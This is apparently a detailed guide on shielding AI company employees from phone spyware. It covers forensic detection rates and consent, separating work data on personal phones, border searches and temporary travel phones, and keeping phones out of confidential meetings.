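There seem to be no published error rates for MVT or iVerify that apply to current spyware, so the following examples use invented figures. Suppose an examination detects 60% of infected phones and wrongly flags 0.5% of uninfected ones.

A company screens 10,000 phones, of which 1 in 1,000 is infected. This rate is between the two that iVerify found among its volunteers.

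| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Not infected | 50 | 9,940 | 9,990 |

The examination flags about 56 phones, but only 6 of them are infected, so a positive result is right about 11% of the time. The company should treat it as a reason to examine the phone more closely, and not tell the employee that someone has hacked the phone.

A positive result is more likely to be right if infections become more common. *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026) reports growing evidence that attackers are hitting ordinary people as well as valuable targets. If 1 in 100 phones were infected, a positive result from the same examination would be right about 55% of the time.

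Now suppose that Apple has warned 2,000 people, and that half of their phones were infected. The examination detects 600 of the 1,000 infected phones and misses 400. It finds nothing on 995 of the 1,000 uninfected phones. Of the 1,395 phones with a clean result, 400 (about 29%) were infected. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of infection from 50% to 29%, which is still far too high to dismiss the warning.

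The remaining risk depends on how likely an infection was beforehand and how many infections the examination can detect:

| Chance of infection before the examination | Detects 30% | Detects 60% | Detects 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% |
| 80% | 74% | 62% | 29% |

A second examination can help if it uses different evidence. If it were as accurate as the first and independent of it, two clean results would reduce the risk that the phone is infected from 50% to about 14%. Running the same indicators on the same backup would add almost nothing, because it would miss the same infections.

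Smalley reported that Costin Raiu's findings after Apple's October warnings were inconclusive. The attacks may have failed, or they may have left no trace that he could see. Citizen Lab has also warned that even simple forensic techniques may trigger Pegasus's self-destruct features.

### Consent and private data

MVT's licence prohibits its use on data from people who haven't agreed to the examination. Employees may find it hard to refuse their employer's request, so the company should make clear that refusing won't affect their job or be reported to their manager. If an employee refuses, the company can still replace the phone and cancel the old phone's access to work systems without looking at private data.

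A backup may contain years of messages, including those of friends and colleagues who never agreed to an examination. MVT's output is also private because it includes copies of all the records it extracts, not just the suspicious ones. Someone checking the finding usually needs to see only the matches, which an examiner can put in separate files.

Diagnostic files are less intrusive than backups, but Barghest's *Mobile triage for Android and iOS* warns that they may contain email addresses, Wi-Fi names and information about app use. The list of apps alone might reveal that an employee is dating or has a medical condition. Diagnostic files are still the better choice for routine checks, with a backup only after a warning or a suspicious result.

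SocialTIC's *Consent for forensic analysis* is a template agreement that identifies the organisation doing the work and the purpose of the investigation. An AI company could adapt it and settle a few further points:

- which devices and records the examiner will copy
- who may see the raw data, and when the examiner will delete it
- what the examiner will do with private information unrelated to spyware
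- whether the examiner may share technical traces with Apple or other researchers
- how the employee can withdraw consent

The employee should receive the full results before the security team gets its short summary. The employee's manager and the human resources department don't need the forensic report. If the examiner works for an outside firm, the company never has to hold the backup, so it has less private data to lose in a breach or hand over in a lawsuit.

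Amnesty International promises not to share a person's forensic information without permission unless the law requires it or sharing it is crucial to helping them. Citizen Lab investigates cases under rules for research on human participants. An employee who gets help from either group should ask what it might publish, especially if a description of their job would identify them.

### When to replace the phone regardless

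Citizen Lab's *Steps to Be Safer After a Possible Targeting* advises people who have received a WhatsApp spyware warning to replace the phone, even if no one has confirmed an infection. The group doesn't know whether this kind of spyware can survive a factory reset on every phone.

An AI company should follow this advice for anyone who receives a spyware warning from Apple or WhatsApp. A new phone might cost $1,000, which is little to spend when there is a 29% chance that the phone of someone who can access model weights has had spyware on it. The company should also replace a phone if an examination confirms an infection, or if nobody can examine it within a few days.

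A Google warning about an attempted login, however, may have nothing to do with the phone, and a single alert from routine screening is probably false under the assumptions above. In either case, the company could lend someone in tier 1 a phone until an expert has looked more closely.

Once the specialist has copied the data, the owner should switch off the old phone and store it safely. It may be useful for a lawsuit, or for a second examination when researchers publish new indicators. Citizen Lab confirmed the infections of Stelios Kouloglou's phone more than three years after they happened.

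## Keeping company data off personal phones without intruding on staff

Since an examination can miss spyware, a company should assume some infected phones will go unnoticed and limit what the spyware could take from them. It could ban work on personal phones, but staff who can't read work messages on the train may then start discussing work on WhatsApp, where the company has no control. The alternatives are to manage only the work apps, manage a separate work area on the phone, or issue a second phone.

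### What the employer controls and sees

Managed work apps let a company apply rules inside particular apps and leave the rest of the phone alone. Microsoft's *App Protection Policies Overview* describes how its Intune software can require a PIN to open work email, stop staff from pasting company data into personal apps and delete that data remotely, all without enrolling the phone in mobile device management (MDM). The administrator can see details such as the phone's model, system version and, on Android, the date of its last security update, according to the IT company Devicie. The rules work only in apps that support Intune, so a company should first check that its chat app does.

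On Android, a work profile is a separate, employer-managed area for work apps and data. Google's *What policies is my organization enforcing on my device?* says the employer can't see personal apps or data. The employer can see the phone's number, serial number and mobile carrier, as well as location information and network activity from the work apps.

Apple's equivalent, User Enrollment, adds a work account next to the owner's personal one. Jamf's *User Enrollment Privacy-by-Design* (2022) reproduces Apple's list of things an employer can't do, such as see the phone's location, unique identifiers or personal apps, or erase the whole phone. User Enrollment reveals less about the owner than Android's work profile, but it also gives the employer less control. For example, the employer can require a six-digit passcode but not a stronger one.

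An employer can also ask for a fuller type of enrolment, but this is a poor choice for a personal phone. Google's *Separate work and personal data on iOS devices* explains that "device enrollment" lets the employer wipe an entire iPhone, including personal data. The UK Government's *Government Cyber Security Policy* bars departments from putting staff-owned phones on their standard mobile device management (MDM) system, because it would expose too much personal data and someone might wipe the phone by accident.

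| Arrangement | What the employer controls | What the employer sees | Main cost | What spyware on the personal phone can still reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No work access | Nothing on the phone | Nothing | Slower replies, and a temptation to use private apps | Nearby speech, and anything staff write about work in private apps |
| Managed work apps | Rules inside those apps | Phone model and system version | A licence for each user | Also the data and login sessions in those apps |
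| Work profile or User Enrollment | Work apps and accounts, and a few settings such as the passcode | Work apps; on Android, also the phone and serial numbers | Management software and setup time | Also work email, calendar and files in the work area |
| Separate company phone | Up to the whole company phone | Up to everything on the company phone | A second phone and mobile plan | Nearby speech, and any work account or login approval on the personal phone |

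Using the work profile to avoid buying second phones, as Google advertises, saves little money for the people who most need protection. If a phone costs $900 and lasts three years, and a mobile plan costs $25 a month, a second phone costs $600 a year. Giving one to each of 200 people in tier 1 would cost $120,000 a year, which an AI company can easily afford. The inconvenience of carrying two phones is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost.

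The UK government doesn't let ministers, senior officials or others at higher risk use personal phones for work, and instead gives them government-owned phones that also allow personal use. Other staff may use their own phones only for limited, lower-risk data, and never to administer systems. Infosecurity Magazine quotes a researcher at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying, "You cannot do all your organization's functions securely with just BYOD" (bring your own device, meaning work on staff-owned devices). She told companies that had given such devices administrator access to revoke it immediately.

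An AI company could follow the same pattern. Tier 1 staff would get a company phone or have no mobile access to work. Tier 2 staff could use managed apps or a work profile for less sensitive material, and tier 3 staff could use managed apps for ordinary email and chat. Nobody should be able to reach model weights, or the systems that control access to them, from a personal phone.

### Why an implant can get past the separation

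A work profile and User Enrollment both depend on the phone's operating system. Apple says that when someone enrols an iPhone, the operating system creates separate encryption keys for the work data, and that it destroys them when enrolment ends. While the phone is enrolled, the system has to use those keys to decrypt a work email whenever the owner opens one.

The operating system blocks an ordinary malicious app on the personal side from reading work data, which helps against spyware that poses as a normal app. But an implant that controls the kernel can bypass this block. It can read a work app's memory after the system has decrypted the data, or copy what appears on the screen. The iPhone implant GHOSTSABER can already upload every file belonging to a chosen app, and there is no obvious reason why a "work" label would stop it.

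An app PIN has the same weakness, since an implant can wait until the owner enters it. Rules against copying text or taking screenshots share this weakness because software on the phone has to enforce them. These rules mainly prevent accidents, such as an employee saving a confidential document to a personal cloud account.

The separation still reduces the damage because it lets a company choose which work data reaches the phone. An implant can't copy a file that was never on the phone and that the phone's login can't open. Under the UK policy, for example, departments should allow access to an individual calendar or specific files, not to the whole document library.

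### When a second phone helps

A separate company phone puts work data on different hardware, so an implant on the personal phone can't simply read it. But the two phones often share more than their owner realises:

- **Accounts.** If both phones use the same Apple or Google account, messages, passwords and browsing history may sync between them.
- **Messages.** A colleague may send a work question to the employee's private WhatsApp, or the employee may forward a document to read later.
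- **Login approvals.** If the personal phone receives the codes or approval requests for work accounts, whoever controls it may be able to log in to them.

The company should set up the company phone with a new account and number, and stop letting staff approve work logins from their personal phones. Staff should give the new number only to colleagues, because an attacker who knows it can try to infect the company phone directly. The company phone should have few apps, and its hardened mode should be switched on.

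A company phone that allows personal use, like the one UK ministers get, is more convenient but brings back some of the risk. If the user installs social media and private messaging apps on it, strangers can reach the device that holds the work data. For tier 1 staff who already carry a personal phone, a work-only phone is the better choice.

Neither type of company phone stops spyware on a personal phone from listening through its microphone. If an employee discusses a new model on the company phone while an infected personal phone is on the desk, the attacker can still hear the employee's side of the conversation.

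### Stolen codes and stolen sessions

An implant can steal login codes from text messages or an authenticator app. If it copies the app's stored secret, the attacker can produce every future code without further access to the phone.

When an employee logs in with a hardware security key, the website sends a random number, called a challenge. The key signs it with a private key that never leaves the device, and the website checks the signature. Each login uses a new challenge, so an attacker who records a signature can't reuse it. The signature is also tied to the website's address, which is why these keys resist phishing.

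A passkey uses the same method, but its safety on an infected phone depends on where the private key is stored. Many passkeys sync between the owner's devices through a cloud account or password manager. Syncing is convenient but gives an attacker more places to look for a copy. A device-bound passkey stays on one device, ideally in a security chip that won't release the private key even to the operating system. An implant then can't copy the key, although it might get the chip to sign a login by tricking the owner into approving one.

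The UK policy recommends phishing-resistant login methods wherever staff use credentials to open government systems. For important accounts at an AI company, the safest such method is a hardware key that staff use only with their work laptop, so that logging in never involves their personal phone.

A hardware key can't protect the session cookie, or similar token, that a website issues after a login. An attacker who copies the token might not need the key, because the website accepts the token as proof that the login has already happened.

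Shorter sessions limit how long an attacker can use a stolen session token. If a session lasts 30 days and the attacker steals the token at a random moment, it will work for another 15 days on average. With a 12-hour session, the average is 6 hours. But shorter sessions help only if the attacker loses access to the phone, because an implant that is still running when the employee logs in again can copy the new token too.

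Some services tie a session to a key in the device's security chip, so a copied session token doesn't work on another device. An attacker can still use the session from the infected phone, but this is slower and may be easier to notice. The most valuable systems should therefore require a tap on a physical security key before each important action, such as granting someone access to model weights, and not just at login.

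### Requiring a current system version

A company can block work apps on phones running outdated software. This gives staff an immediate reason to update, and the company only needs to know the version number. The UK policy recommends such checks, which return a yes or no and collect nothing private.

Microsoft's *Data protection framework using app protection policies* describes how to block phones below a minimum iOS version or, on Android, below a minimum security patch date. It reserves its strictest settings for people whom well-funded attackers are likely to target. Those settings also delete the work data if the phone appears to be jailbroken (stripped of the manufacturer's restrictions).

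Microsoft suggests basing the minimum iOS version on what its own apps support, which is the current major version and the one before. That is too lenient to protect against spyware. A single minimum number can also admit unpatched phones, because Apple maintains several major versions at once. In iOS 18.7.3 and iOS 26.2, Apple fixed one of the Safari flaws that DarkSword used. A rule that required "18.7.3 or later" would have admitted a phone with iOS 26.1, which has a higher number but lacked the fix. It is simpler to require a recent release of the newest major version.

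The rule should match the company's update deadlines and warn employees before blocking them. It also needs an exception for employees who have just received a threat notification. Their access should end at once, but the app shouldn't prompt them to install an update that could destroy evidence.

A phone that passes the check may still be infected, and an implant that controls the system might be able to falsify the version the phone reports. Microsoft also describes an Android check that uses the phone's hardware to detect modified system software. This check is harder to fool, but it may miss an implant that runs only in memory and leaves the installed system unchanged.

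### How staff feel about monitoring

The best study of employees' views on security software is *My Privacy for their Security* (Stegman, Trottier and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 258 people in Canada and the United States whose employers required such software and interviewed another 22. In the survey, 59% had the software on at least one personal device. Only 32% were concerned about their privacy when using it, and 27% were uncomfortable with at least one of five kinds of data collection, such as location tracking or scanning personal files.

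But 13 of the 22 people interviewed underestimated what the software could collect. All five users of one product thought it was just a VPN, although it could also monitor the apps they used and inspect their internet traffic. After the interviewers explained what the software could do, half the participants said they were concerned and two more were somewhat concerned. The interview group deliberately included more people who were dissatisfied with their privacy controls, so hearing the explanation may not account for the whole difference from the survey.

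Interviewees who used the software on their own devices said they always switched it off when they finished work. Only seven people had it on a personal device, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that a company shouldn't rely on protection that staff have a reason to dislike and can easily turn off.

The sample came mostly from the researchers' LinkedIn and Facebook contacts, and most participants had studied or worked in IT, so the findings are a poor guide to the general public but a better one to staff at AI companies. If technically trained people misunderstand what their employer can see, a company can't assume that its engineers will understand it without an explanation.

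Smaller and less direct studies support this. *BYOD Security* (2022) asked Australian employees whether security measures on their own devices invaded their privacy. About 15% said yes, 37% said sometimes and 48% said not at all. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 27 people, so one different answer would change a figure by nearly four points. Employees generally accepted monitoring if it affected only work apps, which favours managed apps and work profiles over full MDM.

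QUT's *Legal and privacy concerns of BYOD adoption* summarises a survey of 542 employees in the United States, Germany and South Korea. Legal worries made people see more risk in using their own devices for work. Respondents in all three countries still thought the benefits outweighed the risks, though by a smaller margin in the United States. The survey measured people's intentions rather than their actual behaviour.

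Staff may also ignore rules that take away too much control. *Work From Home and Privacy Challenges* (Alashwali, Peca and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 214 Americans who regularly worked from home. Few had been forbidden to turn off their camera or microphone during calls, but such bans caused more discomfort than any other situation in the survey. Participants often broke these rules to protect their privacy, or said they would. Staff might respond the same way to a ban on personal phones at work, though the study didn't test this.

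### Privacy limits and the law

A company that manages work data on personal phones should set these limits in writing:

- **Location.** The company doesn't collect it. On Android, work apps can report location to the employer, so staff should be able to refuse them that permission.
- **Personal apps.** The company doesn't ask which ones the employee uses.
- **Remote wiping.** The company deletes only work data, and tells the employee first unless the phone is lost or stolen.
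- **Inspection.** The company looks only at the work area. The UK policy has the same limit, and lets staff refuse to hand over the phone. A forensic examination of the whole phone needs separate consent.

A written explanation also prevents needless alarm. One person Stegman and colleagues interviewed misread a work email app's permission request as a request to wipe the phone. Google's management app for Android asks for location access, which sounds intrusive, but Google's *About Android Device Policy* says the app uses it to look for Wi-Fi networks. When Stegman and colleagues showed participants a short draft notice listing what the software collects, who receives the data and how long they keep it, 21 of the 22 thought it would be effective.

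European law requires much of this. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis for using personal data, must collect no more than it needs and must tell staff what it does with the data. Consent is usually a weak basis at work, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing, but Stegman and colleagues note that the GDPR arguably allows data collection for cybersecurity on other grounds. If monitoring is likely to seriously affect people's rights, the employer must assess the risks first. The UK policy requires such an assessment before any department lets staff work on their own phones. In Germany, a company with a works council generally needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff.

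US law gives employers more freedom. Federal law restricts intercepting communications, but Stegman and colleagues point out that it exempts monitoring in the "ordinary course of business". California's privacy law gives employees of larger companies some rights over their data, including the right to know what their employer collects.

US employers may also have to pay when staff use personal phones for work. California requires employers to reimburse necessary work expenses. In 2014 a state appeals court ruled in *Cochran v. Schwan's Home Service* that this includes a reasonable share of the phone bill when staff have to use their own phones for work calls, even if the calls cost them nothing extra. Illinois has a similar reimbursement law. An AI company in San Francisco that requires an authenticator app on personal phones might therefore owe its staff money. Issuing hardware keys instead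 avoids this possible expense and is more secure than using an app.

### Staff who speak to regulators or journalists

Some AI company employees may want to tell a regulator or journalist about a safety problem. If the company has software on their phones, they may fear that their employer will find out. They could then refuse protection against spyware, even though a foreign government might be just as interested in what they know.

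A work profile or User Enrollment shouldn't reveal a private call or Signal conversation to the employer, but a company VPN that carries all of a phone's traffic, for example, could reveal that someone had visited a newspaper's page for confidential tips. Google says that a VPN inside the work profile carries only traffic from work apps, although its icon appears in both the work and personal profiles. This protects the owner's privacy but leaves the personal browser exposed to infection links inserted by a mobile operator. A company that offers staff a VPN for the whole phone should hire an outside provider that keeps no browsing records, and the company should have no access to the traffic.

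The greater danger may be that phone data is later used for a different purpose. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) reviews cases in which employers' monitoring went beyond its stated aims. A security team that collects phone data to find spyware could be pressed to use that data to find the source of a leak. The company should rule this out in advance, delete routine data soon after collecting it, and let someone outside the security team check who has looked at the data.

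The law gives some protection to staff who report concerns. US securities rules forbid companies from obstructing people who report possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain safety staff for reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. The National Labor Relations Act protects many employees below supervisor level when they discuss working conditions together, and this can include talking to the press. The EU's whistleblower directive protects reports to authorities, but it protects public disclosures only under certain conditions.

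These laws mostly cover what an employer does after it learns of a disclosure, and they often protect people who talk to journalists less than people who talk to regulators. An employee considering talking to either should get independent legal advice and avoid using company devices, accounts and networks. The company can make this easier by saying openly that its phone security programme will never involve asking staff whom they talk to.

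### A researcher who wants work chat on her phone

Suppose Maya, a researcher in tier 2, works on an unreleased model. She has an up-to-date iPhone in Lockdown Mode and wants the company's chat app on it so she doesn't miss urgent messages in the evening.

The security team first asks what an employee needs to read on her phone. She needs to know when an experiment has failed or a meeting has moved, but the research discussion can wait until morning. The company therefore lets her phone open a few channels for scheduling and alerts, keeps the research channels on her laptop, and hides the text of messages in notifications.

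Next, the team chooses the least intrusive arrangement that works. If the chat app supports management without enrolment, Maya installs it and signs in. The company sees her phone's model and system version, and Lockdown Mode stays on. If the app needs User Enrollment, Apple requires her to turn Lockdown Mode off while she enrols. She also has to delete any copy of the app she installed earlier, since the company can't take it over.

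Maya signs in with her hardware key, and the session lasts seven days. When an important update comes out, the app warns her, and it stops opening if she hasn't installed the update by her deadline.

The team also limits how many days of past messages Maya's phone can open. Suppose an implant runs on the phone for 10 days before anyone notices. The attacker gets 100 days of conversation if the phone can open the last 90 days of messages, but only 17 if it can open the last 7. The company has to enforce this limit on its server, because an attacker with Maya's session could otherwise download the older messages.

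Maya receives a one-page notice of what the company can see, and she can remove the app whenever she likes. If she would rather keep work off her phone entirely, the company lends her a second phone at no cost and without asking why.

Six months later, Apple warns Maya of a spyware attack. Within the hour, the company ends her chat session from its server. It doesn't delete the work data or remove the phone from management yet, because that could destroy evidence. With User Enrollment, it would also destroy the keys to work data that an examiner may want to see. The team assumes that the attacker has read the scheduling channels and checks them for anything that should have stayed on the laptop. Maya moves to tier 1, gets a company phone and stays on the project.

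## Travelling and holding sensitive meetings

Travel and confidential meetings can expose an employee even if the company has kept most work data off the phone. Someone may get hold of the phone at a border or in a hotel, and an attacker can listen to a meeting through an infected phone. The best protection in both cases is to carry a phone that holds very little data, or to leave the phone elsewhere.

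### Spyware, border searches and extraction tools

Mercenary spyware works much the same abroad as at home, except that the government of the country being visited can get more help from its own mobile operators. Updates and a hardened mode are still the main defences. Neither helps if a border officer asks the owner to unlock the phone and then scrolls through the messages. The only defence against that is to remove the messages beforehand.

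A forensic extraction tool connects to a phone, usually by cable, and copies its contents. Police and border agencies buy these tools from companies such as Cellebrite and Magnet. To open a locked phone, the tool has to exploit a flaw or guess the passcode. The vendors spend months looking for such flaws, so an updated phone is much harder to copy, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation advice summarised in anoni.net community's *美國邊境電子裝置搜查的件數與出國前的判斷* (2026). The foundation also recommends using a long, unique passcode and switching the phone off before the checkpoint, so that most of its data is encrypted.

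Someone with physical access to a phone can also install spyware on it. Amnesty International reported in 2024 that Serbian authorities had unlocked a journalist's phone with a Cellebrite tool and then installed spyware called NoviSpy. An employee who gets a phone back from an official should consider that it may now contain spyware.

### How governments use temporary phones

A temporary phone, or burner phone, is one that an organisation issues for a trip, with few accounts and little data on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the European Commission was giving burner phones to staff travelling to the United States. Commission spokesman Balazs Ujvari denied that the Commission had told staff, in its travel advice or any other document, to use disposable phones on official US trips (LaPresse, 2025). The next day, a spokesperson confirmed that the Commission gives such phones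 to top officials, but denied that the practice was new or connected to the US (Martin, *EU confirms issuing 'burner phones' to top officials*).

These statements are compatible, since the Commission could issue the phones without a written instruction. beSpacific's *EU issues US-bound staff with burner phones over spying fears* reposts the newspaper's report. It adds that officials described advice for everyone travelling to the US to turn their phones off at the border and put them in protective sleeves.

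The US government took stricter precautions for President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. His delegation used temporary phones and left personal devices on Air Force One in Faraday bags, which block radio signals, according to Financial News (2026). It also banned hotel Wi-Fi and shared USB chargers. Business Today (2026) cites a Fox News report that executives from companies including Apple and Nvidia were also told to avoid personal devices. *US orders travelers on Air Force One to throw away gifts* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports that travellers also had to discard their temporary phones.

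After a second visit in November, the crew collected White House staff's spare phones to destroy or wipe them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Air Force One journalists required to surrender phones over espionage fears*. Reporters had to keep any phone they had used in China in a Faraday bag until the plane landed. Those who had brought a spare for the trip could go back to their usual phone, but the rest had no phone for the flight. Officials at first gave no reason beyond security, according to Katz (2026) in *Reporters' Phones Confiscated Aboard Air Force One After Trump Leaves China*.

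Nobody seems to have published how many infections these measures prevent, but they reflect the judgement of governments that know a lot about phone hacking, partly from hacking phones themselves.

### Before the trip

The company first has to decide which phone the employee will take. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2023) says this should depend on the traveller, the event and the destination. For anyone attending a high-profile event such as a global summit, it recommends travel devices with a separate network and extra monitoring. An AI summit that ministers attend would qualify, even in a friendly country.

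The company should issue a recent iPhone or Pixel as the burner phone, with all updates installed and the hardened mode on, because a cheap phone that gets late updates is easier to infect than the phone it replaces. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Travelling Overseas With Electronic Devices* (2021) recommends new accounts as well as new devices. The phone then needs only a new number, an encrypted messaging app, a few contacts and the travel documents.

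The University of Bath asks its staff to request a temporary device at least three weeks before a high-risk trip. An AI company should be able to provide one within a few days, since some trips come up at short notice.

The company should also suspend the traveller's access to model weights and security systems until they return. A stolen session or a forced login then gives an attacker much less access. The company should do this for everyone with such access who makes a high-risk trip, so that nobody takes it as a sign of distrust.

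Private trips may be riskier than business trips, for example when a researcher visits parents in a country whose government wants the company's secrets. The company can't require staff to use a temporary phone on a family visit, but it can offer them one without asking about the trip.

### Crossing the border

Many AI company staff regularly enter the United States, which publishes detailed rules on phone searches. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *U.S. border device searches near record high* reports that US border officers made 47,517 basic searches and 4,564 advanced ones in the first three quarters of the 2026 fiscal year. The total was 32% higher than a year earlier and, according to anoni.net, is already more than 90% of the figure for all of 2025.

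The risk for any one traveller is still small, below 1 in 10,000 according to a checklist by the foundation and EFF. At that rate, a company whose staff enter the US 2,000 times a year would expect at most one search every five years. But officers disproportionately search people who aren't US citizens, and AI companies employ many of them.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026) allows officers to look through a phone in a basic search without any suspicion. An advanced search, in which an officer connects equipment to copy or analyse the contents, requires a supervisor's approval and either reasonable suspicion of a violation or a national security concern. Connecting equipment only to get past a password doesn't count as an advanced search. The rules also cover smart watches and SIM cards.

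This document is especially relevant to AI researchers because it lists "export-controlled information" and stolen trade secrets among the things a search can reveal. Technical files on a phone could therefore prompt questions even if the employee is entitled to have them. Officers must treat business information as confidential, but they may still read it.

Officers may not deliberately open data that exists only in the cloud, and they disconnect the phone or ask the traveller to do so. They may inspect emails and chats that an app has already saved on the phone. Airplane mode does not remove those copies, so staff should remove work apps before they travel.

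A US border officer may ask for the phone's passcode. If the traveller refuses, the border agency can keep the phone, normally for up to five days but longer with approval. US citizens can't be denied entry for refusing, but visa holders may be turned away, and permanent residents may face questions about their status.

The courts have not settled how far these powers go. On 17 September 2026, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that officers need neither a warrant nor suspicion to search a phone (Buia, 2026, *Canadians could face more phone searches at U.S. border after court ruling*). According to anoni.net, this ruling concerned searches by hand. For forensic searches, the appeals court that covers California requires reasonable suspicion, while the one that covers Florida does not. George Anibowei's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the US Supreme Court to decide whether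 officers need a warrant.

Employees should decide before they travel whether they will unlock their phone if a border officer asks. Most should carry a phone with nothing on it that they would mind an officer seeing. The UK's Ministry of Justice tells its staff not to risk their own safety to protect a device, and an AI company should give its staff the same instruction in writing. Staff shouldn't lie to an officer or delete files in the queue. They should carry a lawyer's number on paper, report any search to the security team and change the passcode afterwards.

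Powers to search devices vary by country. Travel Off Path, a travel website, says that UK officers can hold a traveller for up to six hours under terrorism law and demand access to devices without suspicion. It also says that Chinese rules from July 2024 give officials broad discretion to inspect devices. The company's lawyers should check the current law before each high-risk trip.

### In the hotel

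A hotel safe doesn't protect a phone from the hotel's staff or from officials they cooperate with. Brunel University says visitors to China have reported that hotel staff and officials accessed devices left in their rooms. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) tells travellers never to leave devices or login tokens unattended, including in safes and checked luggage. It also advises against keeping a token in the same bag as the device it unlocks, so a security key should go on a keyring or in a pocket.

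Travellers sometimes have to leave their phones unattended, for instance when a ministry requires visitors to put them in a locker. The Intercept (2023) suggests sealing the phone in a tamper-evident bag, which can't stop anyone from opening it but may show that someone did. If an official takes a phone out of sight, The Intercept advises treating it as compromised and buying a replacement locally. A shop picked at random is safer than one the hotel recommends.

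Staff should charge the phone from their own plug, avoid hotel Wi-Fi and restart it every day. They should also avoid connecting the phone to a hire car, which can copy contacts and call records.

### Coming home

Official advice differs on what to do with a phone after a trip. Central Washington University tells travellers to wipe or restore a device before it connects to any network. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises an organisation to examine a suspicious phone in a secure environment first, then restore it from a backup and replace the SIM card.

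After a high-risk trip, an AI company should examine the employee's phone before wiping it, because wiping destroys evidence. The employee hands it over without connecting it to home or office Wi-Fi. The security team should make a diagnostic file on the day of return, before the most detailed logs disappear. The employee then changes any password used on the trip.

The company should keep the temporary Apple or Google account open for at least a year and have someone read its email. Otherwise, it may miss a late threat notification about the trip.

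### How a temporary phone fails

A temporary phone protects an employee only while it stays separate from their everyday accounts and data. The easiest mistake is signing in to their usual Apple or Google account, which can sync years of private data to the phone. If the employee expects something urgent, a relative or colleague can send it to a temporary account.

Messaging apps cause a similar problem. Linking the temporary phone to an existing WhatsApp or Signal account may copy past conversations to the phone, and new messages from every group will appear there too. A new account on the new number avoids this, though the employee has to tell a few people about the account in advance, preferably in person.

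Some travellers carry their personal phone as well as a temporary one. The personal phone can still be infected, searched or used as a microphone, and the mobile operator can see that the two phones move together and work out who owns the temporary one. An employee who can't leave the personal phone at home should keep it switched off for the whole trip.

A reused phone can carry an infection from one trip to the next, since even a factory reset may not remove every implant. Changing the SIM card doesn't hide a reused phone, because the phone also sends the network a permanent hardware number. For high-risk trips, the company should retire the phone after one trip. At $900 per phone, this would cost $36,000 a year for 40 trips.

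### Three trips compared

The table applies this advice to three invented trips. The choices are a judgement.

| | Tier 2 researcher at a conference in a low-risk country | Chief executive at an international AI summit | Engineer with access to model weights, on business in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Own phone | Temporary phone | Temporary phone; watch and earbuds stay at home |
| Work access | Remove work apps before the border | Calendar and a new email account | None |
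| At the border | Switch off | Switch off | Switch off, and expect an inspection |
| At the hotel | Keep it close | Never leave it in the room | Never leave it in the room |
| Confidential talks | Away from phones | In person, with phones outside | Wait until the engineer is home |
| On return | Reinstall work apps | Make a diagnostic file, wipe the phone and reuse it for similar trips | Make a diagnostic file, store the phone and never reuse it |
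| If an official takes the phone away | Stop using it and call the security team | Same | Same |

A researcher returning to San Francisco on a work visa may be unlikely to face spyware, but could be denied entry for refusing a phone search. Carrying an almost empty phone is worth the trouble on that trip, even if the destination was safe.

### Phones in confidential meetings

An implant can use a phone's microphone, so any phone in the room could be recording. Inviting fewer people reduces this risk. If each phone has an independent chance *p* of being infected, the chance that at least one of *n* phones is infected is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative *p* of 1%, this is 3% for three phones, 10% for ten and 18% for twenty.

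Governments often keep phones out of sensitive meetings. US officials frequently leave theirs outside when they visit places such as the Chinese Embassy in Washington, according to MediaOne's *Trump Team Drops Personal Devices During China Visit Over Security Fears* (2026). Financial News reports that the US delegation in Beijing held sensitive conversations only in a temporary shielded room. No public test seems to compare the options below in an ordinary office.

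| Measure | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving phones outside | Recording by those phones | Watches, earbuds and laptops that people bring in; tampering with unguarded phones |
| A shielded bag or box in the room | Live transmission | Recordings that the phone sends after someone takes it out |
| A signal detector | Unnoticed transmission during the check | Devices that record without transmitting |

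Leaving phones outside the meeting room is the best choice because it doesn't depend on what the spyware can do. The phones need to be in a watched locker, far enough away that they can't pick up voices through the door. A shielded container blocks radio signals but not necessarily sound, so an infected phone inside it can keep recording. A phone detector may also react to Wi-Fi or to phones next door, and staff will start to ignore it if false alarms are frequent.

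A rule against phones in sensitive meetings should cover everything with a microphone. Smartwatches can record without a phone, and some have their own mobile connection. Earbuds can send sound to a phone in a nearby locker. A company laptop is usually better protected than a personal phone, but it also has a microphone, so sharing one screen is better than having everyone open a laptop. Staff who use hearing aids or medical devices that depend on a phone need an exception, which they should be able to arrange privately.

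Video calls undo much of this protection, because each remote participant may have a phone on the desk. Automatic transcripts are also a risk. If the meeting software posts a summary to the work chat, an infected phone can collect it later, even if the phone recorded none of the meeting. None of these measures detects a recorder that someone has hidden in the room, as happened at OpenAI.

A ban on phones in every meeting would probably not last long, so the company should limit it to discussions of model weight security, unreleased research that a competitor could use, and negotiations with governments. Someone outside the room should take urgent calls, so that a parent waiting to hear from a school, for example, has no reason to bring a phone in.

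## What AI developers disclose about staff devices

AI developers don't have to disclose whether they follow the advice on phones, work data and travel, so outsiders can't easily find out which ones do. Press reports, job advertisements and Anthropic's share-sale filing have recently revealed more about how these companies defend themselves against spies. Most of this information concerns investigators, offices and the monitoring of staff, and much less of it concerns what any developer does to protect its employees' phones.

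### Intelligence hires and closed offices

In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that large technology companies are catching up with the threat of spying by hostile governments, citing a person familiar with each company's plans. According to Constantin's summary in The Next Web, OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. Its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, joined in August 2025 after nearly 24 years at the FBI.

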